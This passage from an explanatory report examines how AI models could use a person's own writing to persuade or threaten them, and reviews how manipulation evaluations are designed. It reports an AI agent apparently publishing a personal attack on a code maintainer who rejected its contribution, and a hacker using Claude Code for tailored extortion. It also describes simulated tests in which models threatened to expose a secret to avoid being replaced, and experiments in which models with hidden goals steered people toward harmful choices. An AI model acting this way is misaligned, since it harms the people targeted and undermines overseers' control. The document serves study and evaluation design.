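Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is informal and doesn't measure how many people the agent's post persuaded. It covers only people who felt strongly enough to comment, and those who already sympathized with the agent may have been more likely to share its version.

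The attack failed to get the code accepted, and the agent later posted an apology. But Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognized that the author was a program, so he didn't fear a violent stranger. He had already removed his details from the lists that data brokers sell, and he had the time and knowledge to publish a reply the same day. If Ruth found a similar post about herself on the town forum, she might have none of these advantages.

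The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site withdrew the piece. Shambaugh blocks AI programs from reading his blog, and he suspects that a model failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations. If he is right, blocking models from reading your writing doesn't stop them from attributing words to you.

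### How far the agent acted alone

About a week later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. The operator supervised the agent day to day with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the hostile reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running.

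The operator also published the plain-English file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and not to leak private information. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. He says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if somebody asked for one on their websites. The operator switched between models from several companies, so the case doesn't show which model wrote this one.

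Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions to do so, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything. It's much weaker evidence that the operator didn't direct the attack, because the operator could have sent one short instruction at any time.

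Others are more doubtful. Willison (2026), a programmer who linked to Shambaugh's first post, thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but points out that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. Daniel Feenberg, commenting under *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), objects that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The personality file could be fake, and no activity logs are public apart from the agent's actions on GitHub. In one sentence of the statement, the operator seems to admit telling the agent what to say, but a "not" is probably missing.

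The answer matters a great deal for deciding how far to trust such agents, but less for judging what a model can do with a person's record, because a model apparently did the research and the writing either way.

### Extortion and harassment

The matplotlib attack used public information and asked for no money, whereas extortion usually involves a secret and a demand for payment. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand payment. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the scheme affected at least 17 organizations in government, healthcare, emergency services and religion. The hacker threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware gangs do.

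Claude helped tailor extortion demands to their victims. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model analysed stolen financial data to decide how much to demand, and wrote alarming notes that appeared on the victims' screens. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns its AI tool Claude is being used for extortion* (2025) describes the demands as highly personalized. Most reports put them at $75,000 to $500,000.

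Criminals can use personal information to decide how much to demand, which the persuasion experiments didn't test. This could be worth a lot to them even if the wording of the threat makes no difference. Suppose three organizations would pay up to $75,000, $200,000 and $500,000 to keep their records private. A criminal who sends all three the same demand can collect at most $500,000, by demanding that amount and getting it from one of them. A criminal who knows each limit can collect $775,000, or 55% more, though real criminals can only guess at the limits.

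Anthropic banned the accounts involved and shared technical details with the authorities. The published sums are demands, so they don't show what anybody paid. The case also differs from that of a stranger reading Ruth's posts, because the victims were organizations and the material came from their files. Those files may have included employees' emails, but the reports focus on health and financial data.

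In June 2026 a New York man appeared in court on federal cyberstalking charges, according to WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026). Officials allege that he harassed a college student for months, including with racist messages and fake nude images. The case is stronger evidence that AI helps with personal harassment than that a victim's writing does, because a fake nude can frighten or humiliate someone who has never posted any writing.

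In August, a Florida man pleaded guilty in a stalking case after ChatGPT had flagged him (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). The case is better evidence of how the authorities can learn about such users than of what a model adds to a threat.

Clear cases of impersonation based on somebody's own writing are harder to find. Anthropic's report also covers North Korean workers who used AI to get remote jobs by fraud, but they only had to convince employers that they were competent applicants. Someone impersonating Ruth to her sister would have to convince her that the messages came from Ruth.

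### What these cases can establish

A documented case can prove that this kind of attack happens, and sometimes what material it used. The matplotlib case shows that a program can turn a person's work history into a public attack within hours, and in the case Anthropic reported, a criminal used a model to tailor demands to the victims' finances.

Neither case can show that tailoring made the threat more effective, because nobody knows how the same victims would have responded to a generic one. A hospital has a strong reason to pay a hacker who has stolen its patient records, however the note is worded. A plain insult might have bothered Shambaugh just as much, or he might have deleted it and forgotten about it.

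The cases that become public are unrepresentative. Companies can notice abuse of the models they host, but no company monitors someone running a downloaded model at home. Victims who resist also have more reason to speak out than those who give in. A reader of the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet mentions blackmail that must have worked in secret for years.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the public record could be. Suppose 1,000 people receive threats and 100 comply. If 5% of those who comply and 30% of those who refuse go public, the record will contain 5 successes and 270 failures. The threats will appear to work less than 2% of the time, although the true rate is 10%.

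Tailoring could make this worse, because people can show their friends a generic threat about an unnamed secret, but can't show them a threat about a real secret without revealing it. Successful tailored threats may be the hardest cases to find. On the other hand, a strange and detailed attack makes a better news story than ordinary spam, which may be why so many people have heard of the attack on Shambaugh.

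### Studying threats without making them

A randomized trial would solve the comparison problem by sending some people a generic threat and others a threat based on their posts, then comparing how many complied. But participants would have to believe that a stranger meant to hurt them, and asking for their consent in advance would reveal that the danger wasn't real. Telling them afterwards would be too late for anyone who had already panicked, confessed to a partner or resigned from a job. Sending the threats could also be a crime.

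Phishing trials avoid most of the ethical problems of testing blackmail on people because the harm is small. An employee who clicks a fake link learns about it at once and loses a few minutes. People can also agree in advance to receive test emails without knowing which ones they are, whereas they can't sensibly agree to be blackmailed.

The restrictions may make models look less dangerous than they are. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, argues that people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also be unethical and unfair. Linch therefore considers the covert Zurich experiment on Reddit more realistic than most, because the models so readily used false identities. The point about realism is fair, but it wouldn't justify a covert trial of real threats.

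Researchers could fill some of these gaps by asking a random sample of adults whether they had received a threat, what the sender knew about them, whether they complied and whether they told the police. Such a survey would reach people who never appear in the news. A commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post describes closing a social media page after about 300 bots carrying the commenter's personal information sent insults, and complains that the police aren't equipped to help. Nobody can check a comment like that, but a survey could estimate how common such experiences are.

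The main difficulty in measuring whether tailored threats work better than generic ones is sample size. Suppose 2% of adults received a threat in the past year, and a fifth of those threats were tailored. A survey of 10,000 people would find 160 who received generic threats and 40 who received tailored ones. If tailoring doubled the rate of compliance from 5% to 10%, eight people would have complied with a generic threat and four with a tailored one, which is far too few to detect even a doubling. Criminals also choose their targets, so people who receive tailored threats may have more money or more to hide. Some victims will also lie to the interviewer.

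Records of extortion could provide a better comparison. If a criminal sent the same letter to many people, quoted a leaked password in only some copies, and gave each version its own cryptocurrency address, researchers could use the public ledger to compare payments to each address. Whose passwords leak isn't quite random, but it's probably less connected to wealth or guilt than a criminal's choice of targets would be. Insurers and the firms that negotiate with hackers could compare demands with payments.

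Model providers can see whether a user pasted in somebody's posts and what the model wrote, which a victim usually can't. But they rarely learn what happened after the user sent the resulting message. Linking their records to police reports would be the most informative approach, but it would raise serious privacy problems for users and victims.

### Attention and the gap between the laboratory and the world

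Cases of ordinary persuasion, by contrast, seem puzzlingly rare. Models were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers in experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first reported in June (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) looked for signs of this ability in November's US midterm elections and found almost none.

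Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations haven't done much better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

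Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments sign up for a long conversation and pay attention throughout, while a real campaign has to compete for people's attention. Simon similarly argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention.

A very persuasive model can have almost no effect on an election if hardly anyone talks to it. In the campaign that had chatbots canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If all who replied had shifted by 12.9 points, the models' average effect on political attitudes in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 0.22 points. If the only voters to shift had been the 10 to 20% of those who replied who kept talking for an hour or more, the average would have been between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

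The election result is weaker evidence. The average advert for candidates below the presidential level moved votes by about a point in 2020, so even a clear improvement from AI could be hidden by a four-point polling error with other causes. AI-generated adverts are also very different from conversations, and campaigns may use AI because it is cheap. The results are evidence against an enormous effect of AI persuasion, but they can't rule out a useful one. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If that's right, campaigns would save a quarter to about half, which is worthwhile but hard to detect in a vote count.

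Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that current models are somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasive ability. Linch defines this ability broadly, including skills such as building relationships and attracting attention, which a ten-minute conversation doesn't test.

The argument about attention suggests that tailoring could get more people to open a message, but neither Tadepalli's evidence nor Simon's can test this. Experiments pay everyone to read the message, so they can't detect the effect. Ruth, for example, might ignore a text about the high street but answer one that mentions her radio. In the phishing trial at the German university, tailoring raised clicks by about half among comparable staff. If it did the same for replies to the campaign's chatbot, the reply rate would rise from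 1.7% to 2.6%, and the total effect would also rise by half. By contrast, personal information increased attitude change by only about 5% once people were in conversation. Laboratory experiments could therefore underestimate the gain from tailoring, although a click on a work email is a poor guide to whether a voter will talk politics with a chatbot.

### Whether threats have the same problem

People are more likely to notice a threat than an argument about a bus stop. In Anthropic's extortion case, the notes appeared on the victims' screens, and few people would ignore a message that named their employer and quoted something they regretted writing. Tadepalli limits the argument to political and social media persuasion, so the lack of visible AI influence in the midterms is weak evidence about blackmail.

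Threats, by contrast, are limited by whether the recipient believes them. Anyone can claim to know a secret, and spammers often do. Another reader of World Spirit Sock Puppet points out that people who receive an email offering stolen nude photographs of a friend would probably assume it was a virus. Including one true detail in the message can overcome that doubt.

In an invented example, half of all recipients read a threat, and a fifth of those who believe it comply. If 1% of readers believe a generic threat, one person in 1,000 complies (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2). If 40% believe a threat that quotes something damaging they really wrote, 40 in 1,000 comply. Most people have probably written nothing so damaging. If one target in 20 has, and the rest receive the generic threat, about three in 1,000 comply overall. Tailoring could therefore make a large difference to a few people but a modest one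 to the average, so a survey that reported only the average would miss most of the danger.

A believable threat can still fail. Readers of the same blog discuss why a blackmailer would ever carry one out. Publishing the secret after the victim pays gains nothing, and publishing it after a refusal gives up the only leverage and adds to the legal risk. Carrying out the threat makes more sense for a blackmailer who needs other victims to take the threats seriously. That might apply to an agent that can write to thousands of people, or to an operator whom nobody can trace.

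Public posts also give a blackmailer less leverage than private files, because anyone can already read them. Ruth's remark about calling in sick is worth paying to suppress only if her old employer hasn't seen it and wouldn't otherwise look.

For this reason, somebody who has only a person's posts may do better to shame them openly. One of the blog's readers suggests that an accusation does more damage without a demand, because it looks less self-interested. The same reader expects AI blackmail to be mostly implicit. The attack on Shambaugh partly fits this description. It urged the project to judge code on its merits, but it didn't say what would satisfy its author, so Shambaugh had to work that out himself.

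Shaming brings back the problem of attention, because other people have to read the message. Shambaugh's case spread widely after he wrote about it himself, partly because no AI agent was known to have done this before. Once such attacks are common, each will attract fewer readers. But a shaming post doesn't need a large audience to do harm. If only Ruth's old employer read a post about her sick day, she would still lose a reference.

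## What evaluations of manipulation measure and miss

Before releasing a model, developers usually test what it can do to judge how dangerous it could be. Some developers include manipulation in these tests, which are called capability evaluations. But the manipulation tests mostly measure how well a model can influence a stranger, so they could easily miss an improvement in how well models use a person's own writing to persuade or intimidate them.

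### Reasons to include or exclude persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a main risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion among them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria a danger must now meet to be included in the framework: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet them and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. The company pointed to its support for C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and for state laws on the same subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI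 Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes this argument and finds it unconvincing. He adds that OpenAI's own model o3 recommended putting persuasion back in the framework.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for elections, where nobody has found a large effect of AI persuasion. But its alternative, recording where content comes from, does little about messages to one person. If a stranger emailed Ruth a threat, the record might not make it less frightening.

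Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). This matters for persuasion because such training sometimes made models considerably more persuasive in the British conversation experiments.

Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it to change.

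For models that reach the threshold, the framework recommends only moderately strong protection against theft. Google DeepMind argues that costlier security isn't justified because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Both arguments fit political campaigns better than blackmail, because a threat can cause harm within hours and victims who are hiding a secret are unlikely to warn others.

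The threshold also leaves out much of what a sender might do with Ruth's posts. It covers people who interact with the model, but Ruth might only receive a letter that someone else asked a model to write. It also requires harm on a severe scale, and frightening one person doesn't meet that requirement. In April, Google DeepMind added a lower tier for significant but less severe harm, but so far it doesn't include manipulation.

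Other developers fall in between. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dual-use capabilities the company assesses. In 2024, Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in which people gave their views before and after reading an argument.

European rules on manipulation focus on outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. To apply these rules, evaluators therefore have to find out how a model's messages affect people, rather than only count the tricks in them.

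The British government's AI Security Institute has done this on the largest scale. Its researchers worked on the conversation experiments in which personal information added 0.43 percentage points to attitude change. Those experiments are the closest any institute or developer has come to testing the use of a person's own writing, because in some conversations the model was given the person's explanation of their opinion.

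### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants rated their initial view from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five turns or read cards that argued for one side.

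The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer a risky fund. In one condition, its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they did not mention tactics and told it not to deceive the person or make up information. The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed ended up on the side that the model or the cards promoted.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
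|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling the model to manipulate made a clear difference only for health. For public policy and investment, the two versions of the model differed by about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Yet on public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't.

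Some tactics may be counterproductive. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded, while those whose conversations included attacks on other groups were more likely to be. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

In the investment task, 60% to 62% of participants who talked with the model staked part of a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The model had no clear effect on donations to policy groups or spending on supplements.

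None of this measures how much tailoring helps. A conversation differs from a set of cards in length, detail and responsiveness, and the experiment didn't test a generic message from the same model. The cards also varied in strength. The health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did poorly by comparison.

The researchers' way of counting changes would also hide small gains. Someone who started at 60 on the model's side had to reach at least 80 to count as having a stronger belief. If reading Ruth's posts helped the model move her from 70 to 71, this measure wouldn't register it.

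Google DeepMind uses experiments like these to decide whether a model has reached its threshold. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective, and its results didn't come near the level that would trigger an alert.

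Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, reports that the model also stayed below the alert level. The card warns that tests may not bring out everything a model can do. One reason could be that the tests withhold information about the target, while a real manipulator would use whatever was available.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that the company's researchers are looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and that they will study how agentic capabilities affect manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest studying highly personalized techniques that exploit vulnerable people. A test combining these ideas might let the model look up what the person had written.

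### An experiment with harmful choices

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could steer people towards choices that were clearly bad for them. The 233 participants considered invented situations, such as buying a product or dealing with a conflict, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to an agent.

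One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had only a hidden goal, and 41.5% with the agent that also had strategies.

The financial results were worse, but the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. Its results section gives 28.3% for the helpful agent and 61.4% for the agent with only a hidden goal, while its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%. The difference is large either way, at 33.1 or 26.5 points. The agent with strategies reached 59.6%.

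The added strategies therefore made no clear difference to people's decisions, just as the instruction to manipulate made little difference in Google DeepMind's policy study. A model with a hidden goal seems able to find its own ways to influence people. Participants mostly found the manipulative agents helpful, but in the financial situations, 28.9% of those who interacted with the agent given strategies mentioned, unprompted, signs of an ulterior motive.

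The agents had different goals and strategies but knew the same amount about each person, so this experiment can't measure the gain from tailoring either. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial options (p = .03), though the researchers looked at several traits and one such result could be chance. If it's real, a manipulator might gain more by using people's posts to choose a victim than by using them to write the message.

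Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health could make them vulnerable to distress. They had good reason to, but this probably removed some of the people a manipulator would look for.

### Simulated targets, model judges and refusals

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also run tests without them. These mostly measure something other than whether a message works.

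| Test | What it measures | Whether the model sees the target's own writing |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Changes in beliefs or behaviour | Usually only what they write in the conversation |
| Simulated targets | How often the model uses manipulative tactics | No, because the target isn't a real person |
| Model judges | Whether a conversation contains known tactics | Only what appears in the conversation |
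| Refusal tests | Whether the model agrees to try | Usually not, because the request is about a topic |
| Simulated blackmail | Whether the model chooses to make a threat | Yes, but the correspondence is fictional |

Some tests use a second model to play the person being targeted. Akbulut and colleagues had a model play people with varying expertise and resistance to advice. With these simulated people, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies when told to and 22.3% when not told to. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people, which the researchers attributed to differences in how real and simulated people behave.

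A tester could give the second model Ruth's posts and ask it to play her, but this would be a poor test of how well a message is tailored to her. In the studies of personality, two models' descriptions of people matched each other much better than they matched the people. If the model writing to Ruth and the model playing her both mistook her for an extravert, a message written for an extravert would work on the simulation but might fail on Ruth.

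Developers also use a model as a judge to detect manipulative tactics in conversations. Akbulut and colleagues' judge correctly classified 94.8% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57.3% of a harder set. Human labels may not be a reliable standard, since experts agreed only slightly with the judge (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) and no more than chance with other people (−0.046). Automatic scores also differed from human ratings in Cima and colleagues' work on replies to abusive comments.

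Even a perfect judge could miss manipulation that depends on personal knowledge. The judge checked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A polite, accurate letter from a heart charity might use none of them and still arrive on the anniversary of Ruth's husband's death. The judge could detect the problem only if it had Ruth's posts as well as the letter.

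Refusal tests measure whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including ones about mass murder. In earlier tests, from August 2025, even the most cautious model attempted such persuasion in about a quarter of cases.

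Google DeepMind's outside testers had a more reassuring result for Gemini 3 Pro, finding a low rate of overtly harmful responses to about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. The two results show how much a refusal rate depends on the test, but they don't necessarily contradict each other, because the tests used different prompts and the outside testers counted harmful responses rather than attempts to persuade.

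A tailored message can also avoid the subjects that refusal tests cover. Most people would see nothing wrong with asking a model to write Ruth a kind letter about heart disease. Whether the request is manipulative depends on why the sender chose Ruth and when the letter will arrive.

Anthropic's simulated blackmail tests in 2025 gave models something like a target's own writing. The models managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that someone planned to replace them and had a damaging secret. Models from several developers often responded by threatening to reveal the secret.

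These tests measured whether models would make threats. No real person received one, so the results can't show whether the threats would have worked. The models also made the threats to protect themselves, whereas a blackmailer would be using a model as a tool. Finding the secret was easier than noticing one awkward remark in two years of posts about potholes and radios.

### An experiment with four kinds of message

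A better test would randomly assign people to receive one of four kinds of message, all written by the same model. One group would get a generic message. A second would get a message based on a short list of traits inferred from their posts, and a third would get one based on the posts themselves. The fourth would get a message based on another person's posts, presented to the model as the recipient's own.

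| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Inferred traits minus generic | The value of a short description of the person |
| Own writing minus generic | The gain from tailoring when the model has the posts |
| Own writing minus inferred traits | What the posts add to the description |
| Own writing minus another person's writing | The value of having the right person's posts |
| Another person's writing minus generic | The effect of extra material that belongs to somebody else |

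Suppose a generic message moves people by 8 points, a message based on their own posts by 9.5, and a message based on another person's posts by 7. The last two differ by 2.5 points, but tailoring adds only 1.5 points over the generic message. The other point comes from false personalization making the message less persuasive than the generic one. If the message based on another person's posts had moved people by 9 points, 1 of the 1.5 points gained would have come from giving the model more material, whoever wrote it.

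Ruth would notice at once if her message were based on a 25-year-old footballer's posts. Posts by another retired cyclist would make a harder test, and would show whether the model was using anything specific to Ruth. Researchers could include both kinds of stranger if they had enough participants.

The generic message should be the best of several already tested, since a hastily written one would make tailoring look better than it is. The model should infer the list of traits from the same posts it reads in the own-writing condition, so that the two conditions differ only in what the list leaves out. If the list fails, a questionnaire could show whether the traits were wrong or were no use for persuasion.

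All four messages should have the same maximum length, but the researchers shouldn't require them to contain the same number of facts. If the model leaves out two good arguments to make room for a mention of Ruth's grandmother, that is a drawback of tailoring. Paid participants will read whatever they are sent, so a separate trial would have to test whether tailoring gets more people to open a message.

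### How many people the experiment needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups,

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. The table assumes that people's attitude change has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

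| Difference to detect | People per group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 pp | about 34,000 | about 136,000 |
| 1 pp | about 6,300 | about 25,000 |
| 2 pp | about 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 5 pp | about 250 | about 1,000 |

Detecting a gain as small as the 0.43 points in the British experiments, which collected about 77,000 responses, would take about 136,000 responses, each from a different person. Detecting a 2-point gain would take fewer people than took part in Google DeepMind's nine studies. Testing all five comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction would increase the number of people needed per group from 1,600 to about 2,300.

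Researchers could reduce these sample sizes by having each person read four messages on four different issues, one from each condition in random order. People who are easily persuaded would then affect every condition equally. If a person's responses to different messages had a correlation of .5, about 17,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.43 points, instead of 136,000. But someone who reads a generic message right after one that mentions their radio may guess what the experiment is about.

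An average gain of 0.43 points could also come from 1% of people moving by 43 points while the rest didn't move. That would be much more worrying than a small shift in everyone, and might be easier to detect. Suppose 5% of people shift by at least 40 points after a generic message and 6% do after one based on their posts. Detecting that difference would take about 8,200 people per group, roughly a quarter of the number needed to detect the change in the average.

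### Whether these tests are worth running

One argument against testing models with a person's own writing is that tailoring seems to add little. In the British experiments, telling a model to use facts increased attitude change by more than five times as much as personal information did. A developer with a limited budget might learn more by testing better prompts, longer conversations or further training. Testing with people's own writing also requires researchers to collect their posts, which creates a privacy risk.

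This is a reasonable argument for leaving such tests out of the routine checks before every release, but a weaker one for never running them. The small estimates mostly come from studies that gave the model a list of traits or a statement written for the experiment. Researchers haven't measured the gain from giving a recent model someone's actual posting history.

Models also have much easier access to people's writing than they did during most of the experiments. Some chatbots can remember earlier conversations with the same user, which may include things that Ruth would never post on the town forum. Agents can search for a person's posts themselves, just as the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh looked up his work history. We learn little about either situation from tests that give the model no information about the person.

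The possibility of severe harm to a few people is another reason to test, but the experiment with four kinds of message would only partly address it. The experiment could find people who change their minds dramatically. Threats need separate tests because an experiment that measures opinions could miss people who are frightened by a message but don't change their minds.

A sensible compromise would be to run the experiment once, using a leading model and enough people to detect a gain of 2 points. If no gain that large appeared, developers could reasonably go back to testing generic persuasion and repeat the experiment when models had clearly become better at using long histories. If one did appear, the existing tests would be underestimating what models can do, and developers would need to add people's own writing to the input.

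### Consent and substitutes for threats

Participants in this experiment could agree in advance to let researchers read their posts and to receive messages that might draw on them, without knowing which kind they would get. This might make them more suspicious, but it would affect all four groups. But people who agree to share their posts probably care less about privacy than average, so the experiment could underestimate how many people would find a tailored message creepy.

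Google DeepMind's studies show that participants can consent to some deception. The researchers invented charities, funds and supplements, then explained everything in a video and quizzed participants to check that they had understood. An experiment with people's own posts should also let them see what the model wrote and withdraw their data. Ideally, posts about illness, bereavement and other people would be removed before the model reads anything.

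When one group in an experiment receives messages based on another person's posts, those messages can reveal details of that person's private life, such as a divorce. Researchers should use people's posts this way only with their consent, and should check the messages for names and other identifying details before sending them.

Frightening people with real threats would be unacceptable even with their consent, but researchers can test some of the abilities that a threat depends on. They could ask a model to pick out posts that a volunteer might regret, and the volunteer would then privately mark which of these they would want to delete. This would measure how well the model finds sensitive material and give the volunteer a privacy check.

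Researchers could also test believability with harmless messages. Volunteers could read several notes, some by a model that had seen their posts and some by a model that hadn't, and say which writers seemed to know something about them. A threat relies on the same impression, but a pleasant note that mentions a volunteer's cycling route could test it without scaring anyone.

Tests of threats should use a fictional target. A refusal test could give the model a made-up person's posts and check whether it agrees to use them to intimidate that person. Participants could then say how the character would probably react to the threat, although they are likely to imagine the character being braver than they would be themselves.
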